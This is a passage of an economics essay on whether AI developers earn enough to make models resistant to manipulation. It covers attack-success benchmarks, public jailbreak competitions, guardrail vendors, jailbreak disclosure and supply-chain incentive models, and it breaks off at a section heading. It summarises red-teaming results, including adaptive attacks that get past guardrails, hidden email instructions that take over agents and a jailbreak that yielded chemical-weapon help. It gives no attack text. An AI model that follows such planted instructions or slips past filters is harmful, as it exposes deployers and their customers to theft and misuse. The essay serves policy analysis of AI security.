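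A buyer could not rank the models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from their system cards alone. Gray Swan's benchmark allows a rough comparison because every model faced the same attacks. Unequal safeguards are unlikely to explain the gap between Claude's 1% and its rivals' 24% to 53%, because Gray Swan tested Claude without filters designed for prompt injection, while the public versions of rival models may have had some. The benchmark can therefore separate a robust model from a very fragile one, but it can't rank models with similar results. In the test of screen use, for example, there were two successes in 2,800 attempts for Fable 5.1 and five for Opus 5, a difference Anthropic itself attributes to chance. Rankings also go out of date quickly. Google and OpenAI have released new generations since September, and by 11 November Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was already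 reviewing the card for Fable 5.1's successor.

### What thousands of attackers have found

Public competitions address the shortage of skilled attackers by offering prizes to anyone who can break a model. HackAPrompt, an early one held in 2023, collected more than 600,000 attacks, as its organiser Schulhoff recalls in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*. The competition showed that instructing a model to ignore attacks did not work at all.

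In late 2024 Gray Swan entered 25 models in a jailbreaking championship and hid their names from the participants. A model failed if someone got it to produce every harmful output on a list. AI Frontiers reports that 23 of the 25 failed, and that the other two were Gray Swan's own heavily defended prototypes. A Gray Swan co-founder co-wrote the article. Hiding the names kept participants from going easy on Gray Swan's models, but the company still chose the list, the rules and the models.

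A larger contest in spring 2025, which Gray Swan ran with support from the UK's AI Security Institute, was closer to what a bank would need. Participants tried to make agents built on 22 models break their deployers' rules in 44 realistic scenarios. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 worked. Every model failed at least sometimes, and most rules were broken within 10 to 100 attempts. A model's robustness was only weakly related to its size or ability, so buyers could not safely assume that the most capable model was the hardest to trick.

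The overall success rate of about 3% is of little use to a buyer because it mixes attempts by experts with those by casual participants. A comparison between models is more useful, provided each attracted similar attackers. Competitions also supply attacks for later tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* draws on 19 competitions and 8.5 million conversations to publish safety results for 78 models. In November 2026 it put the chance that a single attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The system cards lack such direct comparisons between developers, but this one concerns a kind of misuse that costs a bank very little.

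When attacks from a competition are reused as a benchmark, the models that were in the competition do worse than others, because participants tailored their attacks to those models. Anthropic therefore leaves such models out of its comparison. A buyer who doesn't know about this effect could penalise a developer for having let the public attack its model.

### Products sold as protection

A bank that can't judge the model might buy a defence against manipulation from a specialist, but Schulhoff argues that this market is worse. He writes that AI security companies mostly sell two products: automated attackers that find weaknesses, and "guardrails", which are usually models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs. In the sales pitch, the vendor attacks the customer's model, shows the alarmed head of security the results, and offers a guardrail that supposedly catches almost every attack.

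Schulhoff objects that the demonstration always succeeds. No current model is perfectly robust, so a good automated attacker will find thousands of ways through any of them. A test that robust and fragile models both fail doesn't help a buyer tell them apart. He also objects that vendors test guardrails on fixed attacks designed for other models. He worked on the adaptive attacks of 2025, which broke guardrails and other defences. In his live competitions, guardrails slowed people down but didn't make them give up.

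He has products to sell, including courses and attack tests run by people. He has also conceded that his essay misdescribed CaMeL, a defence that restricts an agent's permissions according to the task. He thinks there is no need to worry about manipulation in 99% of deployments, a view close to that of Raff and colleagues.

Anthropic's results are a partial answer to Schulhoff. Filters cut the stronger coding attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80% and stopped every attack on that model in the browser test, so screening does have some effect. But neither attacker had adapted to the filters, which is the weakness he complains of. Gray Swan had trained its coding attacker against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged, and the browser attacks came from tests on an older model. With 200 tries per scenario, the coding attacker still got through at least once in 36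 of 40 scenarios. Anthropic also builds its filters for its own models, and an outside vendor's might do less well.

Part of the industry has moved towards his position. Researchers from Google, NVIDIA, Gray Swan and several universities argue in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) that firms should treat the model as a component they can't trust and enforce security in the system around it. They want this to complement work on robustness. The bank builds much of the surrounding system itself, so it can't learn how safe the refund assistant will be from anyone else's test of the model.

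### Tests, certificates, warranties and disclosure

An independent tester can spread the cost of skilled attackers over many buyers, so no single buyer has to pay for a $77,000 test. Governments already do some of this testing, as CAISI did with DeepSeek. Gray Swan keeps the questions in its tracker private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents buyers from seeing whether the questions resemble their own uses. Testers also make mistakes. Gray Swan found that in earlier tests for Anthropic it had labelled some runs "without thinking" when the models had reasoned before answering.

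Certification gives purchasing departments test results in a form they can use. One example is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents released in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for certified agents. Applicants undergo an audit and attack tests by outsiders, and must repeat the tests to keep the certificate. Repeated testing suits a product that changes every few months better than a single examination would. Still, like a bank's own entry test, a certificate gives developers no reason to go beyond the pass mark.

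Older certificates have a poor record of identifying trustworthy products. Anderson pointed out in 2001 that vendors who paid for their own security evaluations could choose the most lenient laboratory. Benjamin Edelman of Harvard later found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The seal was easy to get, and dubious sites had the most to gain from it. A certificate for AI agents could become similarly unreliable if the certifier's income depends on how many applicants pass.

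If a developer's warranty covers losses from manipulation, buyers don't need to test the model's robustness themselves. In the earlier example, suppose both models would be worth $110 if nobody manipulated them. Expected losses of $10 for the robust model and $50 for the fragile one reduce those values to $100 and $60. If each developer covers all losses, the robust model costs its developer $85 plus $10 in expected payouts, or $95, while the fragile one costs $50 plus $50, or $100. The warranty therefore makes the robust model cheaper to supply.

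Real warranties would cover much less. A bank with full coverage has less reason to keep refund limits low. After a loss, the developer and the bank would dispute whether the model or the bank's permissions were to blame. Many losses could also occur at once, since the same malicious email can compromise every agent that reads it, and a small developer might not be able to pay. Some cybersecurity companies do offer warranties, usually with a cap and conditions.

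The remaining remedy is to collect the weaknesses that outsiders find after a model is on sale. Many developers pay for such reports through "bug bounties", but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that these programmes keep buyers from learning what was found. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. They write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any definite way to report a jailbreak, and that both companies' bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and similar weapons require a confidentiality agreement that can last indefinitely. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI leave jailbreaks out of their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence that its model would give step-by-step help with a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

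Developers also rate the severity of the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and a high severity rating makes their product look bad. Acknowledging a report can also be a legal risk, because a plaintiff might later use the record to show negligence. Anthropic has a more open channel for reporting jailbreaks that involve hacking, with no confidentiality agreement required, but it set this up only after the US government had reportedly forced it to suspend access to Fable 5.

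Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports all year, grade them by one standard, warn every affected developer at once, and let researchers publish after a limited delay. Computer security has had a similar body since 1988, and in July 2026 a group of American universities released a tool that sends reports about AI into that body's process. Buyers would benefit most from the clearinghouse's statistics on how many jailbreaks people had found in each model, how serious they were, and how long the developer took to fix them.

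Those counts would need careful reading, because a model with 50 reported jailbreaks may be more robust than one with five if a hundred times as many people attacked it. The proposal is also mainly about dangerous misuse, so a hidden instruction that makes an assistant refund $100 might never be reported to the clearinghouse.

A standing public reward, which the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed for ordinary software in 2002, would be easier to interpret. If a developer offers $25,000 for a working attack on a realistic refund assistant and nobody claims it for a year, finding one probably costs skilled people more than that. Buyers could compare models by the size of the unclaimed reward, as long as the developer did not decide alone which claims counted. The bank would then know roughly how much a thief would have to spend. A thief who spent $25,000 on an attack would need 250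 refunds of $100 to recover the money, which would give the bank 250 chances to notice.

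## Whether the developer is paid for the safety it supplies

Even if the bank can tell which model is harder to manipulate and wants to buy it, the developer profits from having made that model robust only if it receives enough of what the bank saves through the access fee.

Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain is the most direct theoretical test of this premise. It covers safety failures in general, including toxic replies and unqualified advice, so manipulation is only one of the failures it could describe.

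### The stages of the model

One developer sells access to m deployers, which compete with one another for customers. Events happen in this order:

1. The developer chooses its safety investment, n, measured in units of training data.
2. Each deployer bargains separately with the developer over its access fee.
3. Each deployer chooses how much safety data of its own to add, k.
4. The deployers decide how much to produce, and prices adjust until customers buy it all.

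Every firm maximises its own profit at each stage and foresees how the others will respond later. A deployer's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is what the cost would be with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost of accidents when nobody has added any safety data. β measures how quickly accidents fall as the data grow. If β is 1, doubling the safety data halves the avoidable accident cost. (The curve has the same form as one of Gordon and Loeb's.)

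The symbol ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's general-purpose data carry over to a deployer's own task. If ρ is 0.5, 100 units of the developer's data do as much for the bank's refund assistant as 10 units the bank collects itself. This fits *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), which describes developers as having more technical expertise but deployers as better understanding how people will use the system. Tsoy counts the model's built-in safety as n = 1, so the developer pays only for the other n − 1 units.

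The quantity k + n^ρ is the total safety of the finished product. A deployer adds data until the last unit saves exactly what it costs, which gives the rule

k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

λ is the deployer's price for a unit of data, and A is the profit it loses when its cost per unit of output rises by one. The deployer is therefore aiming for a total of k_m and doesn't care who supplies it. If the developer supplies more, the deployer adds less.

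In the bargaining, each deployer compares using the model with doing without AI, and the two sides split the gain. The developer's share is φ, its bargaining power. If the fee is a flat subscription and the deployers still add some data of their own, the developer chooses

n_s = (mφρλ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ))

where λ_p is the developer's price for a unit of data. The investment that would be best for the developer and deployers together follows from the same formula without φ. Since the developer never collects the whole gain, it invests too little.

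### A market with ten deployers

Suppose there are ten deployers, ρ is 0.5, β is 1, and a unit of data costs $1 million for everyone. The two sides have equal bargaining power, so φ is 0.5. Each deployer would lose $64 million to avoidable accidents if nobody added safety data, so k_m is 8, since 64/8² = 1.

The developer's n units of data are worth √n units of each deployer's own data. Raising n by one unit saves each deployer about 1/(2√n) units, or 5/√n across all ten. Further investment would produce a net gain overall until 5/√n falls to 1, at n = 25. The developer collects only half of the saving, so it stops when 2.5/√n falls to 1, at n = 6.25.

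The table compares these two outcomes with one in which the developer invests nothing. Money is in millions of dollars.

| Developer's level, n | Developer spends | Each deployer spends | All eleven firms spend | Total safety | Extra fees to developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no investment) | 0 | 7 | 70 | 8 | 0 |
| 6.25 (its own choice) | 5.25 | 5.5 | 60.25 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 25 (jointly best) | 24 | 3 | 54 | 8 | 20 |

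At 6.25, the developer earns $2.25 million more than if it had done nothing. At 25, it would earn $4 million less than if it had done nothing. Going from 6.25 to 25 would cost the developer $18.75 million and save the deployers $25 million, but the developer would collect only $12.5 million of those savings. The deployers could cover the remaining $6.25 million of the developer's cost and still be $6.25 million better off.

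Deployers don't pay the developer for the safety it supplies because the developer has already spent the money when bargaining starts. Economists call this a hold-up problem. The developer can no longer avoid the cost, so neither side has to take it into account. Tsoy also describes a collective-action problem. The ten deployers would be willing to pay for more safety as a group, but each negotiates alone and would rather let the other nine pay extra.

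Total safety is nevertheless 8 in every row, so customers get an equally safe product. But because the developer is paid little for safety, the work shifts from the developer, whose data help ten firms at once, to the ten firms, which each pay for much the same thing. As a result, the industry spends $6.25 million more than it needed to.

The formula for n_s doesn't contain b, the cost of accidents. If manipulators become twice as damaging, so that b doubles, the deployers aim for a total of 11.3 and increase their own spending from $5.5 million to $8.8 million each. The developer's choice remains 6.25. In this part of the model, the developer's data only replace data the deployers would otherwise have bought, so its reward depends on the price of data, and larger losses to banks from manipulation give it no reason to do more.

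### When weak payment lowers safety

Total safety stays the same only because the deployers make up the difference. If the developer alone supplies more than k_m, the deployers add nothing and total safety no longer stays the same. In the example, this happens if k_m is below 2.5, or if k_m is 8 and there are more than 32 deployers.

With 100 deployers, each in a separate market so that k_m is still 8, the developer would choose n = 137, for a total safety of 11.7. The jointly best total would be 14.7. Both totals are higher than with ten deployers because the developer can recover its costs from more customers. But weak payment now makes the product less safe, and each deployer loses about $5.5 million to avoidable accidents, compared with $4.3 million at the jointly best level.

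The largest developers have far more than 32 business customers, so this may be the more realistic case for attacks that threaten all of those customers. It is less realistic for attacks that depend on one bank's refund rules, where the developer's general training carries over poorly.

Deployers may also be unable to add much safety themselves. A bank that rents a model can train it further only as far as the developer allows, and it can't do for the model what OpenAI did with GPT-Red. If the ten deployers can add nothing, the developer raises n from 6.25 to about 29.5, because its customers depend on it entirely and its data now prevent accidents instead of sparing customers safety work they would otherwise do. Total safety is still only 5.4, compared with 6.8 if the developer collected the full benefit.

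The developer's small investment in the first example was thus partly free-riding on its customers. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian explains how free-riding depends on the way people's efforts combine. In one case, reliability depends on the sum of their efforts, much as in Tsoy's model. Only the party with the most to gain per dollar of cost does any work, even though another party may be able to do it for less. Suppose a working system is worth $2 to the developer and $12 to the bank, and a unit of effort costs the developer $1 and the bank $3. The bank gets $4 of value per dollar of cost and the developer gets $2, so the bank does all the work, at three times what each unit would cost the developer.

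In Varian's "weakest link" case, reliability depends on whoever makes the least effort. An attacker who wants a bank's customer records may be able to fool the model or break into the database behind it, and will choose whichever is easier. Nobody gains by making one much stronger than the other. The bank would therefore match a badly paid developer's low effort rather than make up for it.

Which case applies depends on the attack. The bank can make up for a fragile model with a low refund limit, because the money is safe if either the limit works or the model resists the attack. An agent that handles confidential email has no equally simple safeguard, so the bank has few ways to make up for weaknesses the developer didn't fix.

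### Why competing deployers may overspend

So far, the example has taken the deployers' target of 8 as given. That target may not be best for the industry, because deployers compete partly through their costs. A bank whose assistant causes fewer accidents can charge less and win customers from other banks. The bank counts those customers as a gain, but the industry gains much less because other banks lose them.

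Tsoy uses γ for how similar the deployers' products are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ten deployers and γ at 0.5, the industry's total profit would be highest if the developer supplied all the safety and the total were about 4.3, but competition raises total safety to 8.

This is overspending only from the industry's point of view. Lower costs also lower prices, and if customers' gains from lower prices are included, the best total is 7.7, almost what the market supplies. That figure omits any direct harm to customers that the deployer doesn't pay for. If accidents hurt customers by as much as they cost the deployer, and more data could prevent this harm, the best total would be 10.6, and the market would again supply too little.

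More competition doesn't always increase safety. If the number of deployers in the same market doubled to 20, each would sell less and so gain less from cutting its accident costs. The target would drop from 8 to about 6.1. The developer would invest more because it had more customers, but the increase would have little effect on the total.

The developer's investment in safety also depends on the type of fee. Businesses often pay for models by the token rather than by flat subscription. A charge per token raises the cost of every sale, so the deployer sells less and loses customers to competitors. In the example with γ at 0.5, each dollar the developer collects this way reduces the deployer's profit by about $1.23. The developer therefore gets less from the bargain and lowers its investment from 6.25 to 4.1. Tsoy concludes that subscriptions increase both the developer's profit and its safety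 investment.

### What a regulator could change

In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for the finished product's safety has no effect at or below 8, since the deployers already aim for 8. A minimum of 10 would raise total safety to 10, but the developer would still choose 6.25 and the deployers would pay for the rest. If the minimum were too strict, some deployers might stop using AI.

A minimum of n = 25 for the developer, by contrast, would leave total safety at 8 but reduce joint spending to $54 million. The deployers would gain $12.5 million and the developer would lose $6.25 million. A subsidy covering half the developer's data costs would also bring n to 25, without that loss to the developer, and the government could recover some of the money by taxing the firms that benefit.

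If the government paid half of the deployers' data costs, they would raise total safety to 11.3, but the developer would cut its own level from 6.25 to about 1.6. It would do so because its investment saves the deployers from buying data, and that saving is worth less when data are cheaper.

Fines for accidents increase b and therefore total safety, though they also reduce profits and might slow the adoption of AI. All these results assume that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the rules perfectly. That assumption is very optimistic for resistance to manipulation, where a stronger attacker can raise a model's failure rate from 3% to 91%.

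### A weak rule that makes products less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reached a more worrying result. Its model extends the same researchers' *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), which studied how a developer and the firms that adapt its AI model share revenue and work. In the simplest version of the new model, a developer brings a product to safety level s₀ and one deployer raises it to s₁. Safer products earn more revenue, and the two firms agree how to split that revenue before either invests. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

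With an equal split and every other constant set to 1, the profits are

developer: s₁/2 − s₀²

deployer: s₁/2 − (s₁ − s₀)²

Without regulation, the deployer adds 0.25 to safety regardless of what the developer has done, because any further effort would cost it more than it would earn. The developer also contributes 0.25, so final safety is 0.5. Each firm earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the law requires the deployer's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4, below the 0.5 it already reaches. If the developer does no safety work, the deployer now has to add the whole 0.4 to stay legal. The deployer earns only 0.04, which is still better than leaving the market, while the developer's profit rises to 0.2. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

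Without the law, the developer would have lost out by supplying no safety. The deployer would have added its usual 0.25, final safety would have been 0.25, and the developer would have earned 0.125. In this example, a legal minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 protects the developer from the consequences of its neglect. Below 0.375, the developer does better by supplying as much safety as before, and above 0.5, the product becomes safer than it was before the law.

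Laufer and colleagues proved that whenever both firms get part of the revenue, some weak safety minimum imposed only on the deployer will backfire. The range of harmful minimums is wider when the developer's share is larger. In simulations where firms could also invest in performance, and work on either safety or performance affected the cost of the other, regulating only the deployer led the developer to work on performance and leave safety to the deployer.

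Regulating both firms can make both more profitable. If the law requires the developer to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the deployer to reach 1, final safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The firms could agree to these levels without a law, but the deployer would be tempted to do less once the developer had finished its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest that companies may sometimes ask for regulation because it guarantees that their partners will do their share.

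Unlike Laufer and colleagues, Tsoy never finds that weak regulation backfires, and attributes the difference to their simplified costs and to their not modelling competition and bargaining in detail. The reason is easiest to see in how the deployer responds when the developer supplies less safety. In Tsoy's model, the deployer makes up the whole shortfall even without a law, so a weak minimum gives the developer no new protection. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the deployer adds the same amount of safety however much the developer supplies, unless the law forces it to add more.

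Whether the developer is paid for safety also depends on when the deal is made. In Tsoy's paper, the developer negotiates its fee after investing, so if it leaves more work to the deployers, they gain less from the model and pay less for it. In Laufer and colleagues' paper, the revenue split is set in advance, so the developer can push costs onto the deployer without losing any of its share.

A bank usually agrees a price for a model that already exists, as in Tsoy's version, but it can't cheaply replace whatever robustness the developer left out, which is closer to the rising costs in Laufer and colleagues' version. No supervisor has yet set banks a maximum attack success rate, so the prediction can't be tested on a real case. A regulator who wanted to set such a limit would have good reason to set a requirement for developers at the same time.

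### Sellers, prices and what the buyer can see

Tsoy argues that adding more developers wouldn't change the results much. A deployer with a second supplier can demand a lower fee, but the value of an extra unit of safety stays the same, so the developer earns less but invests just as much. The argument requires some obstacle to switching, because otherwise price competition would leave developers with no profit to motivate investment. It also leaves out that a safer model could win customers from a rival, since customers and developers match at random in Tsoy's simplest version.

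If deployers use a model that anyone can download, no seller collects a fee for improving it. In the ten-deployer example, each deployer would spend $7 million to reach the same total of 8, or $70 million altogether.

It is a strong assumption that the developer bargains with each customer separately. Large customers do negotiate, but many smaller ones pay the same list price whether they expose the model to strangers or only use it to summarise sales reports. Suppose a bank and nine retailers all pay the list price, and halving the attack success rate is worth $30,000 a year to the bank and $2,000 to each retailer, or $48,000 in all. To keep every customer, the developer can raise the annual price by only $2,000, which brings in $20,000. It could instead sell the protection as an extra that only the bank would buy, but this is difficult if the robustness comes from the model's own training.

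Deployers also have to know what the developer has done to make its model safe. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites earlier work on an "accountability horizon", meaning that firms can see little of the supply chain beyond their own contracts. A bank that gets its assistant from a software company, for example, may have no contract with the model's developer. If buyers can't observe the safety the developer supplies, they won't pay for it, and the developer has no reason to invest in it.

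Deployers that guess wrong about the developer's choice will also add the wrong amount of safety. Suppose each of the ten deployers believes the developer chose 25 and so adds only 3 units of its own. If the developer did nothing, total safety is 4 instead of 8, and each deployer's avoidable losses double from $8 million to $16 million.

### Developers without liability, and harms without a price

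Tsoy leaves all accident costs with the deployers because it is hard to hold a developer responsible for what other firms do with its model. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins and Klyman, 2025) gives a practical reason to agree. AI supply chains lack the modular design and replaceable parts that help other industries find, isolate and correct faults.

Tsoy finds that merely dividing the existing losses between developer and deployers changes neither safety nor profits, because the developer adds its expected share to the access fee. By contrast, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that developers would invest more in safety if the law made them pay part of the losses. It follows the legal economist Steven Shavell in reasoning that where several parties can each reduce a harm, any party without liability will tend to do too little.

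The two views rest on different assumptions about contracts. For this case, Tsoy assumes that the developer and each deployer can agree on the deployer's safety investment as well as the fee. If the firms can't observe or enforce promises about that investment, it does matter who is liable. In Tsoy's model, liability for harms that neither firm paid for before can also increase investment, provided that training can prevent most of those harms. If training can't, the new costs mainly shrink profits, so the firms have less to gain from safety.

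The assumption that developers pay nothing is also becoming less accurate. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, to makers of defective software and components. California's case against OpenAI is testing how far existing law can hold a developer responsible for what its models and agents do.

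The model doesn't cover catastrophes, because its mathematics requires accident costs to be small compared with the deployers' profits. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus. A deployer can't lose more than everything it owns, so its willingness to pay for safety can't reflect a harm of that size.

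### An attacker who looks for the weak spot

The assumption that matters most for manipulation is that accidents fall smoothly as safety data increase. Tsoy shows that the main results don't depend on the exact formula for c, as long as the curve is smooth and each extra unit of data reduces accidents by less than the one before. This is plausible for ordinary errors but less so for manipulation, because manipulators, unlike ordinary customers, choose their questions to make the assistant fail.

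There is some evidence that training can make a model robust to a fixed attack with a reasonable amount of computing. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed public data on classifiers built from Pythia, a family of open language models. The computing needed to bring the attack success rate below 10% grew as the model's size to the power of 0.6, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. The exponent is considerably uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.42 to 0.78, and Canale makes no claim about today's leading models.

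But the attacker can spend more too. Canale notes that in the research behind those data, attacks improved faster with scale than the defensive training did. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that larger models made attacks more expensive but didn't reduce jailbreak success to match, and it cites earlier work in which extra computing reliably helped the attacker. In Tsoy's terms, b rises whenever attackers improve. The deployers respond by aiming for more safety, but the developer doesn't as long as the deployers are still supplying the rest.

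A rational thief can also put a sudden drop in the smooth curve. Suppose each attempt on the bank's refund assistant costs the thief $1 of time and a success brings in $100. Attacking is profitable as long as more than 1% of attempts succeed. If the developer cuts the success rate from 2% to 1.2%, the thief carries on and may try more often. If the developer cuts it further to 0.9%, attacking is no longer profitable and the thief stops. Varian found the same pattern in a contest between a defender and an attacker. If the defender gets more value per dollar of effort than the attacker, it does just enough to make the attacker give up.

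Weak payment can do much more damage on such a curve. Suppose it would cost a developer $40 million to get below the 1% threshold, and this would save ten deployers $6 million each. The work would save $60 million in total, so it is worth doing. But a developer that collects half of the savings gets only $30 million, so it doesn't do the work. A deployer can't profitably do it alone either if that would cost, say, $10 million to save $6 million. Doing only half the work would save nothing, so neither the developer nor the deployers invest, and the thief keeps collecting refunds.

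## Whether competition between developers strengthens the incentive

Tsoy's model leaves out how developers compete for customers. A developer might win a bank's business by offering an AI model that is harder to manipulate, or by releasing a more capable one a month sooner with some of the safety work undone. Competition strengthens the incentive only if making models harder to manipulate wins more business than releasing them sooner.

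### What a good name has to be worth

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when sellers keep promises that no court will enforce. In their model, buyers can judge a product only after using it, but they then tell everyone, and nobody buys again from a seller that cheated. Even so, every seller cheats if competition has driven the price down to the cost of a good product, because there is no profit on future sales to lose. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality. Sellers keep their promises only if the price includes a premium above cost. Adam Smith similarly thought that goldsmiths earned high wages because customers had to trust them with precious metals.

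Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out how large the premium must be. (A journal published a later version in 1983.) Let p be the yearly price of a robust model, c_h the cost of supplying it, c_l the cost of supplying a fragile model that buyers take for a robust one, and r the interest rate. An honest developer earns p − c_h every year, which is worth (p − c_h)(1 + r)/r today. A developer that cheats earns p − c_l once and then loses its customers. Honesty pays if

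p − c_h ≥ r(c_h − c_l)

In the earlier example, the robust model cost $85 to supply and the fragile one $50. At an interest rate of 10%, the premium must be at least 10% of the $35 saved by cheating, or $3.50, so the price must be at least $88.50. Buyers would pay that much. A fragile model worth $60 to them costs $50, which leaves them $10 better off, so they will pay up to $90 for a robust model worth $100.

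That leaves only $1.50 to spare, and the calculation assumes that buyers always discover the truth within a year. Shapiro also considered qualities that are hard to detect even after purchase, and gave safety features as an example. Write x for the chance each year that buyers discover a model is fragile and blame its developer. A developer can also lose business for other reasons, such as a rival's more capable model, so write h for the yearly chance that it loses the business for good in this way. The condition then becomes

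p − c_h ≥ (r + h)(c_h − c_l) / (x(1 − h))

| Buyers discover the truth (x) | Developer loses the business anyway (h) | Premium needed | Price needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $3.50 | $88.50 |
| 50% | 0% | $7.00 | $92.00 |
| 100% | 10% | $7.78 | $92.78 |
| 10% | 50% | $420.00 | $505.00 |

Only the price in the top row is below the $90 that buyers will pay.

The chance of discovery is probably low for AI models, because a bank often can't trace a loss to the model, as the dispute over the Binance theft showed. Klein and Leffler point out that if buyers can't tell who made a bad product, the whole industry loses sales. Something like this happened in the autumn of 2026, when banks shut out agents from careful and careless developers alike. But reputation can still work to some extent. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, found that better firms still have more customers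 when buyers judge quality imperfectly even after use, because fewer of their customers leave dissatisfied.

Frequent switching by buyers need not weaken the incentive much. In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers choose at random among honest sellers each time, so a seller can lose a customer today and still expect its share of tomorrow's sales. Fast switching even helps if buyers notice problems quickly, because a developer that loses its customers after a month has saved only a month's worth of safety costs. The incentive weakens when next year's sales depend almost entirely on who has the most capable model, because a developer then can't count on still being in the market to be rewarded for its honesty.

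Money already spent on training, however, strengthens the incentive to be honest. Klein and Leffler compare the price only with costs that a firm could still avoid or recover. Suppose $30 of the robust model's $85 cost repays past training. At a price of $90, losing a customer then costs the developer $35 a year instead of $5, and honesty is barely more profitable than deception even if buyers have only a 10% chance each year of discovering the truth. But this incentive weakens as the model ages, because a developer without customers could avoid the cost of training the next one.

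A minimum standard would also help. If banks' entry tests kept out every model that cost less than $70 to supply, a developer could save only $15 by cheating, and the premium needed in the simplest case would fall to $1.50. Shapiro weighs this benefit against the harm to buyers who prefer the cheaper product.

### When being first pays more than being safe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI, with no customers. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much a team minds losing. Otherwise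 there is a disaster, and everyone gets 0.

Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety slightly, by ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win. But it also adds ε to the chance that its own victory ends in disaster, and it wins one race in n, where n is the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

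s = μ/(en)

or full safety if that figure is above 1. If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The chance of disaster therefore rises from 50% to 80% as the number of competitors grows. If the teams mind losing half as much, two teams take every precaution and five teams choose 0.4.

The race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. For two teams with μ and e at 1, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival takes more risk. AI developers today can follow one another's capabilities through public tests. Buyers need robustness tests that let them compare systems, but a public ranking of capability alone might encourage developers to rush.

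The race ends once one developer wins, whereas real developers sell new models every few months, so a simpler example is closer to their situation. Suppose two developers have new models ready, and another month of training against attacks would bring either one $25 million in extra fees. If only one does the extra training, the other releases first and takes $40 million of business from it. If its rival waits, a developer gains $40 million by releasing now or $25 million by waiting. If its rival releases now, it loses nothing by releasing now but a net $15 million by waiting. Both therefore release now, and each ends up $25 million worse off than if both had waited.

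If the head start were worth only $20 million, both developers would wait. The race argument therefore depends on how much business a short lead brings, compared with what buyers will pay for robustness. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) gives reasons to think a lead is very valuable, including market share and easier access to capital. But customers who can switch easily can also switch back when the rival's model comes out, so a one-month lead may be worth little more than a month's sales.

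### What markets need in order to reward responsible developers

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, connect the two arguments in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They accept that markets normally reward safer products if companies and customers know how safe the products are and customers act on that knowledge. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years also has a reputation to protect. But they doubt that several of these conditions hold for AI, because customers can't inspect a complex system, developers may overestimate its safety, and much of the harm may fall on outsiders.

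Competition can reduce safety even where customers and the law give companies reasons to invest in it. A company that is certain to be first can spend as much time on safety as those incentives justify, but a company with rivals also has to consider the sales it might lose by taking that time. When one company cuts its safety work to move faster, the others have more reason to do the same, and all of them can end up with riskier products and no lead over their rivals.

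Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they still test their drugs for safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers together make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. If so, competition can be harmless when failures are costly enough, and buyers' demand for robustness is only one way to make them costly.

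Askell and colleagues also concede that being first may not be much of an advantage. A later company can learn from the leader's research and from how customers respond, and some studies find that latecomers often do better. They therefore present their analysis as a pessimistic scenario, not a forecast. They add that a race can put pressure on safety even if it has no end point, because companies may keep hurrying to stay ahead. A company with a large lead has less reason to hurry than one with a close rival.

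The two developers in the example could agree to wait. But Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of American antitrust law may deter developers from cooperating on safety, even when it would benefit the public. Developers that share test methods can still compete on price and capability, but an agreed delay restricts competition directly by keeping products off the market. Felstead proposes official guidance and legal safe harbours, though regulators would still have to distinguish agreements to make models safer from those that only reduce competition.

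### An experiment with an imaginary race

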